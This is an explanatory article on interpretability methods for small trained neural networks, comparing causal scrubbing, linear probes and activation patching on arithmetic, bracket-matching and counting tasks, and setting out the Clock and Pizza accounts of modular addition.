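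### Swapping only what shouldn't matter

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a related test for a hypothesis that specifies which activations matter and which variable each one represents. The test replaces every activation with one from another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, the network's performance should not change.

For the algorithm with S and W and the base input (1, 2, 3), the first unit can take its value from any input where i+j is 3, such as (3, 0, 8). The third can take its value from any input where k is 3, such as (7, 7, 3). The second unit supposedly doesn't matter, so its value can come from any input, such as (9, 9, 9). With these replacements, the twin still outputs 3+3=6, but the original outputs 27, which refutes the hypothesis. In a deeper network, the procedure works backwards from the output and makes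 new replacements at each earlier step, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs.

Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They set 100% at the intact network's loss and 0% at the loss with shuffled labels. A hypothesis about which three attention heads pass on the important information, and how two of them work, preserved 88% of the performance. Adding an account of the third head reduced this to 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, each of which could expose an error, so comparing two explanations by their scores alone would favour the vaguer one.

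Causal scrubbing can miss errors that an interchange intervention would catch, because it never changes a variable's value. Suppose someone claims that the original adder's output depends on both i+j in the first unit and the total in the second. Scrubbing replaces each unit's activation with an equal one, so the output stays correct and the claim passes, even though the first unit has no effect on the output. Swapping in a different value of i+j would reveal the error. Redwood Research also note that scrubbing can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the data.

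One of the authors later said that the results had led the team to abandon interpretability, and doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models. Someone replied that explanations of small networks for modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same kind of test.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

A trained network may not follow one algorithm on every input. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10. They then wrote down seven accounts of what a layer might hold:

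| Intermediate value | What remains to be done |
|---|---|
| X, Y or Z alone | Add the other two numbers |
| X+Y, Y+Z or X+Z | Add the third number |
| X+Y+Z | Nothing |

For the base 4+2+8=14 and the donor 3+9+7=19, the account with X+Y predicts 12+8=20. (The paper's own figure gives 19, because it adds 3 and 9 as 11.)

Pîslar and colleagues ran distributed alignment search for each value at each of the 12 layers. The search could use up to 256 dimensions of the residual stream, which holds 4,608 numbers across the six tokens of a question. They could swap each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. The change between those layers was gradual, and every account except the total was only partly accurate there. X+Y did better than the other two pairs. Pîslar and colleagues attribute this to the direction of attention in GPT-2, which lets the position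 of Y draw on X, which comes earlier, but not on Z, which comes later.

The total scored 100% at every layer, including the early ones where the three numbers were still separate. As in the adder that keeps i and j apart, a subspace that carries all the numbers can substitute for their sum. Pîslar and colleagues call this account trivial because it is always accurate and explains nothing about how the network adds.

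To describe the middle layers better, they allowed different accounts to apply to different inputs. They swapped activations between all pairs of inputs in both directions and recorded which swaps each account predicted correctly. For each account, a program then built the largest group of inputs it could while keeping accuracy within the group above a threshold. It kept the largest of these groups and repeated the search on the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end went to the trivial account.

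This produces a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, the share of inputs that a non-trivial account explains. Assigning every input to the trivial account gives 100% accuracy, and applying one non-trivial account to every input gives 100% coverage. At layer 7, combinations of accounts covered more inputs than single accounts when the threshold was between 90% and 100%, but this advantage disappeared at 80%.

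A second task, evaluating logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", has only 64 inputs. At 100% accuracy, the single accounts covered half the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80% accuracy, every account covered all the inputs, even though some describe different ways of evaluating the expression.

A part of the network with no influence on the answer can still score well on this task. Suppose the proposed algorithm first evaluates the inner term, which is either X or "not X". A donor's inner term differs from the base's half the time, and a different inner term changes the answer only half the time (in "X and Y", for example, X doesn't matter if Y is false). The algorithm therefore predicts a new answer in only a quarter of the swaps. Swapping a part with no influence never changes the answer, so it would match the algorithm's predictions 75%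 of the time, and an accuracy of 80% is barely better than that.

Coverage has the same weakness. The inner term is true for 32 of the 64 inputs, and swaps among those inputs never change the predicted answer, so an inert part would cover half the inputs with perfect accuracy. Adding the account in which the network stores X would cover another 16, for a total of 75%. Only the 88% is clearly more than an inert part could achieve with two accounts. Geiger and colleagues guarded against this in their 2021 paper by requiring each group to contain at least one swap that should change the answer, but Pîslar and colleagues' selection procedure has no such condition. The sums are much less vulnerable because they have many possible answers. An inert part would score 10% for X and under 7% for X+Y.

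### What a score below 100% means

The score is the share of tested swaps that produce the predicted result. It is not the probability that the algorithm is correct, or the share of the network that the algorithm explains. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an account is mostly right or completely misleading if 70% of the swaps succeed, and the score alone can't settle this. A score of 70% could come from a correct account with a slightly misplaced alignment, an account that holds for only some inputs, or a different variable that happens to predict many of the same outputs. Even a score of 100% covers only the swaps tested, and some of those might work through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

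In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) traced a middling score to a different variable. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each condition was true half the time. They deliberately started with the crude hypothesis that one place in layer 7 held the final answer. This hypothesis scored about 78%.

They then linked each pair of inputs for which the swaps worked in both directions, and searched for groups in which nearly all pairs were linked. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "A and B" was true. Swaps within each group usually worked, but swaps between the groups often failed. When "A and B" is false, the final answer is the same as C, so a place that holds only C seems to hold the answer. When "A and B" is true, the answer is true whatever C is, so swapping C can't produce a wrong output.

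A location that held only C would score about 81% if it were tested as the location of the answer. In half the swaps, the donor's C is true, so the network outputs "true", as the hypothesis predicts. In the other half, the output matches the prediction whenever "A and B" has the same value on the base and the donor, which happens 62.5% of the time. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 0.81. An analyst who took 78% to mean that the hypothesis was roughly right would have named the wrong variable.

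The failed swaps also helped identify variables missing from the proposed algorithm. Li and colleagues split the final answer into "A and B" and C, and found a place in the network where swapping "A and B" worked almost perfectly. They then repeated the analysis on an earlier place where the swap worked only partly, which led them to identify A and B as separate variables. They concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answer on every input.

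## Do probes and interventions agree on the same arithmetic network?

In the three-unit adder, a probe can decode i+j from a unit that has no effect on the output. But Geiger and colleagues built that network by hand, and training might rarely produce anything like it. To find out, researchers have to apply probes and interventions to the same trained network and compare the results. The results can disagree sharply, even on arithmetic tasks, where researchers know which intermediate quantities to look for.

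### Extracting a digit in another base

Darade and Thorat trained transformers to find a single digit of a number in another base. Each question gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 at the right. In base 7, for example, 500 is written 1313, because 343 + 3×49 + 7 + 3 = 500. The digit at position 1 is therefore 1, and the digit at position 2 is 3. A formula gives the answer directly:

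answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down. For 500, base 7 and position 2, the power Bᴰ is 49 and the quotient is about 10.2. Rounding down gives 10, and 10 modulo 7 is 3. Anyone who knows the formula would naturally look for the power, the quotient and the rounded quotient inside the network.

Darade and Thorat trained three networks of the same design from different random starting points, using numbers from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. Each network had 10 layers, numbered 0 to 9, and a 384-dimensional residual stream. When tested on pairs of numbers and bases that were not in the training data, one network answered 99.5% correctly and the other two answered all of them correctly, for an average of 99.83%.

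A test question lists N, then B, then D. Each position in these transformers can use information from earlier positions, so the model could, in principle, combine N, B and D at the D token to compute the quotient. The two output positions after it predict the two decimal digits of the answer (3 appears as 03 because digits in base 30 go up to 29).

### What the probes found

Darade and Thorat fitted linear probes at every token and layer and scored each probe by R², the share of a quantity's variance that it predicts on data not used for fitting. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores about 0. For comparison, they fitted a linear model to N, B and D themselves.

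| Quantity | Where the probe did best | Probe's R² | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, Bᴰ | D token, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Quotient, N/Bᴰ | D token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Rounded quotient | D token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

These scores make it look as if the network works through the formula step by step. The power is easiest to read in the first layer and the quotient two layers later, both at the first token where the network can combine N, B and D. The answer is easiest to read at the end of the network, at an output position.

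The comparison with N, B and D is less demanding than it seems, because it used plain numbers instead of the embeddings the network receives.

Untrained networks are a better control, and comparing against them weakens the case considerably. Probes could already decode the power and the quotients to a substantial degree from networks with random weights, in some places almost as well as after training. Darade and Thorat therefore measured how much of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score was closed by training. If the score rises from 0.90 to 0.95, for example, training has closed half the gap. Training closed 98% of the gap for the power in layer 0 and 89.1% for the answer in layer 9, but at most 32.8% for the quotients at the D token, in layer 6.

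The way Darade and Thorat tested the probes may explain some of the high scores on untrained networks. The probing questions used only ten bases, which allow at most 58 combinations of B and D. They shuffled the questions before splitting them, so the same combinations appeared in both the fitting set and the test set. A probe with 384 activations can often learn a separate value for each of 58 combinations, so even a perfect score for the power is weak evidence that the network has a general method for computing powers.

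### Cutting the output off from D

If the network followed the formula in stages, the output positions would get the quotient from the D token. Darade and Thorat prevented this by zeroing the output positions' attention to the D token in chosen layers, without intervening on anything else.

| Layers in which they cut the route | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.1% |
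| 0 to 2 | 55.9% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.8% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.0% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.1% |
| All | 32.1% |

The network depends most on what the output positions read in layer 1. Extending the cut from layers 2–9 to layers 1–9 reduces accuracy from 91.0% to 35.1%. Even 32.1% may be little better than guessing, because numbers below 1,000 have at most four digit positions in most of the bases, and some of these positions share an answer.

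Attention in layer 1 uses the D token's representation after layer 0, but the quotient was easiest to decode after layer 2. This timing fits the staged account poorly but doesn't refute it, because the quotient was already highly decodable in earlier layers. The cuts show in which layers the output positions depend on the D token, but not what information they get from it.

### Patching the same route

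Activation patching can identify what information a route carries. Darade and Thorat ran a donor question and stored the keys and values that attention computes from its D token. They then ran the base question, but had the output positions use the donor's keys and values for the D token in every layer. Every token's residual stream, including the D token's, kept its base activations, which makes this a form of path patching.

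The test works because the donor can differ from the base in N, B or D alone. In this example, the base question is 500, base 7 and position 1, with a rounded quotient of 71 and an answer of 1. For each kind of donor, the table gives an example and what two accounts predict for it. The last column gives the average result over all the questions tested on the three networks.

| What differs | Donor question | Prediction if the route carries the rounded quotient | Prediction if it carries only D | Result |
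|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 520, base 7, position 1 | 74 mod 7 = 4 | 1 | Base answer in 100% of cases |
| B | 500, base 5, position 1 | 100 mod 7 = 2 | 1 | Base answer in 100% of cases |
| D | 500, base 7, position 2 | 10 mod 7 = 3 | 3 | Donor answer in 99.84% of cases |

(The second row assumes that the network still takes the remainder modulo 7, because it can read the base from the B tokens.)

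Both accounts predict that a new D will change the answer, so the third row only confirms that the patch works. The other two rows distinguish between the accounts. A quotient depends on N and B, so if the output positions used the quotient, patching one in from a donor with a different N or B should have changed many answers, but it changed none. The output positions use the digit position from the D token and do not use the quotient that a probe can find there. A smaller network with five layers gave almost the same result, with 99.87% of answers following the donor's D and none following its N or B.

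Patching the route in layer 1 alone changed 67.6% of answers to the donor's answer when only D differed, and left 25.1% at the base's answer. The share that changed to the donor's answer ranged from 42.7% to 81.1% across the three networks, so the digit position reaches the output through more than one layer. All these figures count only final answers, so they don't capture any small effect the quotient might have on the digits' scores without changing the top-scoring digit.

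The result may reflect the probes rather than the network. Darade and Thorat fitted the probes by ordinary least squares with no penalty on large weights, and such probes can give large weights to directions that the network doesn't use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) derive the reason from the formula for the weights. When the directions are uncorrelated, each one's weight is its covariance with the target divided by its own variance, so a direction that hardly varies can get a very large weight from a small covariance.

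Emneby and colleagues compared probes with and without a penalty in a small transformer that predicted sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The unpenalised probe's squared error was about 40 times smaller than a suitably penalised probe's. But when they used the probes' directions to change the network's output, the unpenalised probe's error was about 110 times larger than the penalised probe's. A better probe might well have found a different direction for the quotient in Darade and Thorat's network, but it wouldn't have changed the patching result, because the patch replaced everything that the output positions read from the D token, whatever its direction.

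### How N and B reach the output

The output positions still need N and B to answer correctly. To find out where these positions get N and B, Darade and Thorat searched backwards from the output for the attention connections that mattered. For each earlier token, they blocked attention from it in layer 0, then in layers 0 and 1, and so on. They kept the connection if accuracy first fell by more than two percentage points and then continued to fall as they blocked more layers. They then repeated the search from each token whose connection they had kept.

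The resulting circuits contained about 28% of the possible connections between tokens. With all other connections blocked, the networks still got 93.4% of questions right, and 17 of the 18 connections found in any network appeared in all three. The tokens for N, B and D mostly send their information to the output positions separately. Darade and Thorat repeated the search with nine combinations of thresholds on each of the three networks, and only three of the 27 searches found any consistent link between the fields before the output. That link was a connection from the marker in front of N to the marker in front of B.

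A search that blocks connections one at a time can miss connections that compensate for each other, as happened with the subtraction heads in the study by Quirke and colleagues. The circuits also lose about six percentage points of accuracy, so some connections outside them matter. But the search supports the patching result, because it found no other place where N, B and D regularly come together before the output.

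Darade and Thorat limit their claim to the routes into the output positions. They didn't work out what the network does with N, B and D once they arrive there. The network could still be following the formula by computing the power, dividing and rounding down at the output positions, rather than where the probes pointed. Their evidence rules out one specific explanation, that the network computes the quotient at the D token and then passes it to the output positions.

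The quotient can be decoded at the D token partly because random weights already make much of it decodable. Darade and Thorat suggest another possible reason, but didn't test it. A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every position, so if those weights help to form the answer at the output positions, they will carry out similar operations at the D token, where the results may have no use.

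### A similar split in bracket matching

The same disagreement can occur outside arithmetic. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets of up to 40 types. To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

A linear probe could partly recover the nesting depth from the residual stream. On harder versions of the task, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, yet removing the directions it used didn't reduce accuracy. But blocking attention to the most recent open bracket reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

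Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys and found that the directions for depth and distance help determine where attention goes, so we can't conclude that these networks ignore depth. A network may still use a quantity to some extent even when an ablation doesn't affect accuracy. Darade and Thorat's evidence is clearer because they changed the donor's N and B separately in their patches and tested the effect on a specific route.

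### A carry that shows up as a ring

Observation and intervention came closer to agreeing in a network that multiplies. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing down intermediate steps. The networks learned the task only when spaces separated the digits, as in 7 2 1 5 instead of 7215. Three networks trained with spaces got 89%, 80% and 78% of whole answers right, while a single network trained without them got 1%.

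The spaces also matter for the analysis because the network predicts each answer digit at the space before that digit. Satariyan and colleagues call this position the prediction slot, and it has no digit of its own to represent.

In long multiplication, a column's total is its column sum (the sum of its digit products) plus the carry it receives. If the column sum is 47 and the incoming carry is 10, the total is 57, so the answer digit is 7 and the outgoing carry is 5. Carries in this task go up to 30, so they take many more values than in addition.

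Satariyan and colleagues looked for the carry with plots instead of probes. In a PCA of the activations at each slot, the points formed rings or parts of rings. They also used a diffusion map, which arranges points according to chains of close neighbours and so can follow a curve. In the map for column 3 (the thousands, counting the units as column 0), the points were ordered around the ring by their carry after layer 3. After layer 5, the last layer, they were grouped by answer digit instead, as one would expect in a slot about to produce that digit.

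Multiplications without carries occupied only a short arc, while those with many carries filled most of the ring. A group of multiplications with many carries includes more different carry values, so its wider spread doesn't mean that the encoding changes with the number of carries. Each plot comes from a single network.

### Patching the carry

To test whether the network uses the carry, Satariyan and colleagues took a base multiplication with a carry of 10 into column 3 and a donor multiplication with a carry of 5. They replaced the base's activation at one position, after one layer, with the donor's. They then checked whether the digit in column 3 changed to match the base's column sum plus the donor's carry. If the base's column sum is 47 before the carry, the digit should change from 7 (47 + 10 = 57) to 2 (47 + 5 = 52).

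The choice of donor makes a large difference. Suppose the donor's column sum is 33, so its total is 38 and its digit is 8. If the patch transplants the donor's whole result, the network outputs 8, which counts as a failure because the predicted digit is 2. Patching in the average activation of all donors with the right carry, regardless of their column sums, succeeded in about 10% of cases in column 4, which is about how often an unrelated digit would match the prediction.

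Satariyan and colleagues then picked a separate donor for each base, with the closest available column sum. The success rate rose to between 0.85 and 0.95. The two sums were identical in 90% to 96% of cases. If both are 47 and the donor's carry is 5, the donor's digit is 2 (47 + 5 = 52), so transplanting its whole result also produces the predicted digit.

That increase shows how much a different column sum can interfere, but it isn't evidence of where the network keeps the carry. In this comparison, Satariyan and colleagues patched the slot after every layer, including the last, where a patch always produces the donor's digit. They therefore treat the last layer only as a check that the patching works. The useful evidence comes from earlier layers, after which the network can still read other positions and overwrite the slot.

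For column 3 in the best network, that evidence is strong:

| Patch applied after | Share of digits that followed the donor's carry |
|---|---|
| Layers 0 and 1, any position | 0.11 at most |
| Layer 2, prediction slot | 0.46 |
| Layer 3, prediction slot | 0.67 |
| Layer 4, prediction slot | 0.84 |

From layer 2 onwards, patching any other position had almost no effect.

Another test varied the difference between the donor's carry and the base's. If the donor's carry is 3 lower, the digit should drop by 3, modulo 10. For column 3, the digit shifted by the right amount in 95% to 100% of cases for every difference tested. (A difference of 10 is uninformative because it leaves the digit the same.) These percentages are averages over two networks, and the shift is measured from the digit that the network gave before the patch. The 0.84 in the table counts only correct digits, so the network's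 own mistakes can lower it.

### Columns where patching only partly worked

In columns 1 and 7, patching the slot reached its full effect by layer 1 in all three networks, with success rates of 0.78 and 1.00. Both columns are easy cases because the carry into column 1 depends on a single product of two digits, and column 7 has no products of its own, so its digit is just the carry. The columns in between depend on longer chains of carries, and patching their slots worked only in later layers.

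For columns 4 to 6, patching the slot after layer 4 produced only part of the expected shift, even though the plots showed clear rings there. Patching column 4's own slot had no effect up to layer 3 and succeeded in only 15% of cases after layer 4. After layers 2 and 3, patching the slot for column 5 instead changed the digit in column 4 in 36% to 39% of cases.

The network writes the highest digits first, so the slot for column 5 comes before the slot for column 4. At column 5's slot, the network already needs the carry into column 4, because that carry affects what column 4 passes on to column 5. Satariyan and colleagues conclude that the network first assembles this carry at column 5's slot and then relays it to column 4's. They haven't identified the attention heads that would do this.

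If they are right, the carry at column 4's slot may be useful even though patching it has a weak effect. A patch there changes one copy while the neighbouring slot still holds the base's carry, and the next layer can copy the old value back. Patching both slots together would test this directly. A plot of column 4's slot correctly shows that the carry is present, but not that another slot has more effect on the answer at that stage.

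### The carry or the column total

Matching the column sums of the base and the donor keeps differences in column sum from affecting the result, but it also means that the total changes whenever the carry does. If both have a column sum of 47, changing the carry from 10 to 5 also changes the total from 57 to 52. A slot that holds the total would therefore pass the test just as well as a slot that holds the carry.

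A donor with a different column sum would show whether the slot holds only the carry or the total. If the base has a column sum of 47, and the donor has a column sum of 33 and a carry of 5, a slot that holds only the carry should lead to 47 + 5 = 52 and the digit 2, while one that holds the total should lead to 33 + 5 = 38 and the digit 8. Satariyan and colleagues recommend pairs like this, whose sums differ modulo 10. Their unmatched patches met this condition but included the last layer, where the donor's digit necessarily replaces the base's.

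The diffusion map gives some evidence for the carry, since the points after layer 3 follow the carry around the ring and group by digit only at the end. But neither the map nor the network's mistakes show which quantity the later layers read. Most mistakes occur in columns 3 and 4, and the digit is almost always off by exactly 1. An error of 1 in the carry would cause this, but so would a slight error in the angle if the network encodes digits on a circle.

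### Activations that matter but are hard to decode

So far, observational methods have found quantities for which interventions showed little or no use. The opposite can also happen. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that token. Each image contained one to ten black squares and rectangles, and the trained network counted them perfectly.

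Huang and Chang fitted linear probes to predict the count from a single token. They also patched tokens between pairs of images. In a typical pair, one image contained objects A and B, and the other contained only A, in the same place.

| Token | Layers | Probe for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weak | Changes the count |
| Object | Final | Over 90% | None |
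| CLS | Early | Weak | None |
| CLS | Middle | Over 90% | None |
| CLS | Final | Over 90% | Changes the count |

The first row is surprising. In the middle layers, moving object A's token from the image with two objects into the image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1, even though A is identical in both images. By that stage, A's token had picked up information about the rest of the image, and the network used it.

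Some of the mismatch may arise because the probe and the patch tested that token differently. The probe had to distinguish among ten counts, while the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. If the token recorded only "there is another object", patching it could change the answer even though the probe failed to identify the count.

Tests with more objects fit this explanation. When the donor had three objects and the base had only the rectangle, patching the rectangle's token raised the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3. When the donor had four objects, patching the rectangle and any two squares never restored the full count. The middle-layer tokens influence the answer without carrying an exact count.

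The probes also had little data, since each read 768 activations but was fitted on only 750 of the 1,000 images. More images might have raised the weak scores, although the same number was enough for scores over 90% in later layers. Huang and Chang used one trained network and 20 pairs of images, so we don't know how often this happens.

The two rows in which decodable information had no effect need separate explanations. Information about the count may reach the object tokens in the final layers too late to be useful, because these tokens have few remaining chances to influence CLS, and none after the last layer. For CLS in the middle layers, Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding new information from the object tokens, which would override the patch. Similarly, in the multiplication network, a neighbour could restore the old carry in the slot for column 4. In both cases,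 the failed patch shows that changing this token at this layer isn't enough to change the answer, but not that the network would answer correctly without the information.

### Mechanisms that failed on new examples

An intervention can also appear to work on the examples used to find it but fail on others. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a transformer that had learned to add three-digit numbers. The model had 599,296 parameters and three layers, with four attention heads per layer. On held-out sums, linear probes recovered the answer digits perfectly at the positions just before the output, and the carries almost perfectly.

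Activation patching then identified several attention components with strong and specific effects. The author made no further changes to these candidate mechanisms and tested them on held-out data. To pass, a patch had to work in both directions, leave unrelated answer digits unchanged and outperform controls. Some candidates passed, but others failed even though they had fitted the arithmetic well during the search.

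The post refers to a public repository but gives no figures for individual mechanisms, so we can't tell from it how common such failures are. But they are unsurprising. If each digit and symbol in 123+456= is a token, eight positions and twelve heads give 96 combinations to try. Someone who keeps the combinations with the largest effects on one sample of sums will tend to pick some whose effects were large partly because of that sample. The same problem makes correlations unreliable when researchers test hundreds of units. Intervening doesn't remove it, but testing the chosen components on new sums does.

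Trained networks now provide an example of every combination of decodable and used:

| Decodable? | Used? | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The carry (or column total) at the slot for column 3, in the multiplication network of Satariyan and colleagues | The carry orders the points on a ring, and 84% of digits follow the donor's carry after layer 4 |
| Yes | No, along the route tested | The quotient at the D token, in the digit-extraction networks of Darade and Thorat | The probe's R² is 0.96, but a donor with a different N or B never changes the answer |
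| Weakly | Yes | The count at object tokens in the middle layers, in the vision transformer of Huang and Chang | The probe scores poorly, but patching one token changes the count |
| Weakly | No effect found | The count at the CLS token in the early layers of the same vision transformer | The probe scores poorly, and patching the token leaves the count unchanged |

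## How was the algorithm for modular addition worked out?

Nanda and colleagues described a complete algorithm for their modular addition network, from the embeddings to the answer, and supported it with plots, weights and ablations. Later work has confirmed much of that description, but researchers still disagree about how the network combines the two numbers, partly because most of the original evidence fits more than one method.

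### Adding angles by multiplying

The proposed algorithm stores each number as an angle and adds the angles. The network holds only the cosine and sine of each angle, so it can't add the angles directly. It needs two identities from trigonometry:

cos(A+B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A+B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

To add 7 and 6 modulo 10, with digit d at 36d degrees, the steps are:

1. The embeddings turn 7 into (−0.309, −0.951) and 6 into (−0.809, −0.588), with the cosine first.
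2. Attention and the MLP combine the two points. The new cosine is 0.250 − 0.559 = −0.309, and the new sine is 0.769 + 0.182 = 0.951.
3. The output layer compares the result with every candidate digit c. It multiplies the two cosines, multiplies the two sines, and adds the products, which gives cos(A+B−C). The digit 3 gets a logit of 1, the highest possible.

The digits 2 and 4 get 0.809, so the correct answer is only slightly ahead. Adding a second frequency increases its lead, because the candidates that do well at one frequency do badly at the other:

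| Distance of the candidate from the correct digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.809 | 0.309 | −0.309 | −0.809 | −1 |
| Frequency 3 | 1 | −0.309 | −0.809 | 0.809 | 0.309 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

With a single frequency, the best wrong answer modulo 113 would trail the correct one by only about 0.0015. The network of Nanda and colleagues uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

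### Plots, weights and ablations

The first evidence was observational. Nanda and colleagues recorded the network's activations on every pair of input numbers and found periodic patterns throughout. For example, one attention head's weights varied at frequency 35, and one MLP unit's activation varied at frequency 42. The embedding weights were also periodic, with only six of the 56 possible frequencies noticeably present. Later parts of the network used five of those six.

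Waves make an algorithm based on angles plausible, but they don't show that the network computes the angle of a+b. To check this, Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and measured the MLP's activations along each of the ten directions that the output depends on. For the cosine of frequency 14, the two largest terms were 44.6 cos A cos B and −43.6 sin A sin B. These closely match the identity for cos(A+B), which requires the two terms to have equal sizes and opposite signs. A single wave in a+b explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance along each of the ten directions.

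The researchers then intervened by replacing or removing parts of the network's calculation. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 MLP units with formulas fitted to them | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the waves in a+b in the MLP units | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP | 0.00000012 |
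| Remove the ten directions from the MLP | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

These tests add something that the Fourier plots can't provide. A plot shows that five frequencies are strong, but a weak frequency could still matter. The ablations rule this out, because the network does slightly better without the rest. (All the losses except 5.27 are so small that the differences between them hardly affect the answers.)

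But some of the tests are less independent than they look. The weights after the MLP use almost nothing except the ten directions, so removing those directions was bound to ruin the output. Removing a frequency from the logits changes the output after the network has finished computing, so it can show which part of the output determines the answer, but not how the network produced that part.

Nanda and colleagues also used ablations to study how the network grokked, meaning that it memorised the training pairs early and learned to answer new ones much later. They repeated two ablations throughout training, one keeping only the five frequencies and the other removing them. The results suggest that the network memorised for 1,400 passes through the data, then gradually built the circuit over the next 8,000. The loss on new pairs dropped only after that, while the network was discarding what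 it had memorised. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages, so the measures can't show in advance which algorithm will form.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the algorithm described above the "Clock" and found networks that seemed to use a different one. They trained two types of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight and so can only add the embeddings together.

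This difference matters because the Clock has to multiply cos A by cos B. Ordinary attention can multiply because it scales one token's values by a weight that depends on other tokens, but constant attention can't. Even so, both types learned to add perfectly and arranged their embeddings in circles.

Zhong and colleagues proposed that the networks with constant attention take the midpoint between the two embeddings, which lies inside the circle. They called this method the Pizza. For digits, all the pairs in this table have sums that end in 3:

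| Pair | Midpoint | Distance from the centre | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | (−0.559, −0.769) | 0.951 | 234° |
| 8 and 5 | (−0.345, −0.476) | 0.588 | 234° |
| 0 and 3 | (0.345, 0.476) | 0.588 | 54° |
| 9 and 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | None |

The midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own line. Doubling 54 degrees gives 108 degrees, which is the angle of 3, and doubling 234 degrees gives the same angle after a full turn.

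A network can roughly double the angle using absolute values, and two ReLU units are enough to compute one, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. If the midpoint is (x, y), the new point is

(|x| − |y|, (|x+y| − |x−y|)/√2)

For 7 and 6, this gives (−0.210, 0.791), at an angle of about 105 degrees, and the nearest digit is 3. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this circuit.

The two methods give a candidate c almost the same logit, with a, b and c standing for their angles:

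- Clock: cos(a+b−c)
- Pizza: |cos((a−b)/2)| × cos(a+b−c)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the Pizza's answer is weak when a and b are far apart on the circle and disappears when they are opposite, as 9 and 4 are. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another.

### Telling the two apart

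Zhong and colleagues looked for the extra factor in the outputs and then tested the networks in two other ways. The table gives the results for one network of each type.

| Test | Kind of evidence | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the correct logit among pairs the same distance apart, relative to its overall variation | Observation | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the gradients for the two embeddings | Effect of tiny changes | 99.37% | 33.36% |
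| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embeddings | Intervention | 91.4% | 100% |

In the constant-attention network, the distance between a and b accounts for most of the variation in the correct logit, as expected if the network uses the Pizza algorithm. The Pizza uses only the midpoint of the two embeddings, so the same slight change to either embedding has the same effect on a logit, and the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings match. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the gradients usually differ.

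In the most specific test, Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network's embeddings. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular distances between a and b, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. This pattern of errors is much better evidence for the Pizza algorithm than the drop in accuracy alone, since removing most of the embedding could damage almost any algorithm.

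With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. The two formulas differ by only one factor, so the Clock formula would explain about 80% even if a network followed the Pizza exactly. If nobody had proposed an alternative, the Clock formula's 75% might have looked convincing.

The same calculation shows that several pieces of the earlier evidence fit both the Clock and the Pizza, so they can't distinguish the two methods. These are the circular embeddings, the handful of frequencies, the ten output directions, and the damage from removing those frequencies or directions. The improvement from keeping only the waves in a+b also fits both, because this ablation would replace the Pizza's varying factor with its average, about 0.64, and so turn its output into a Clock's.

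In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 80% expected from a pure Pizza. This precise observation distinguished the two formulas better than the ablations did.

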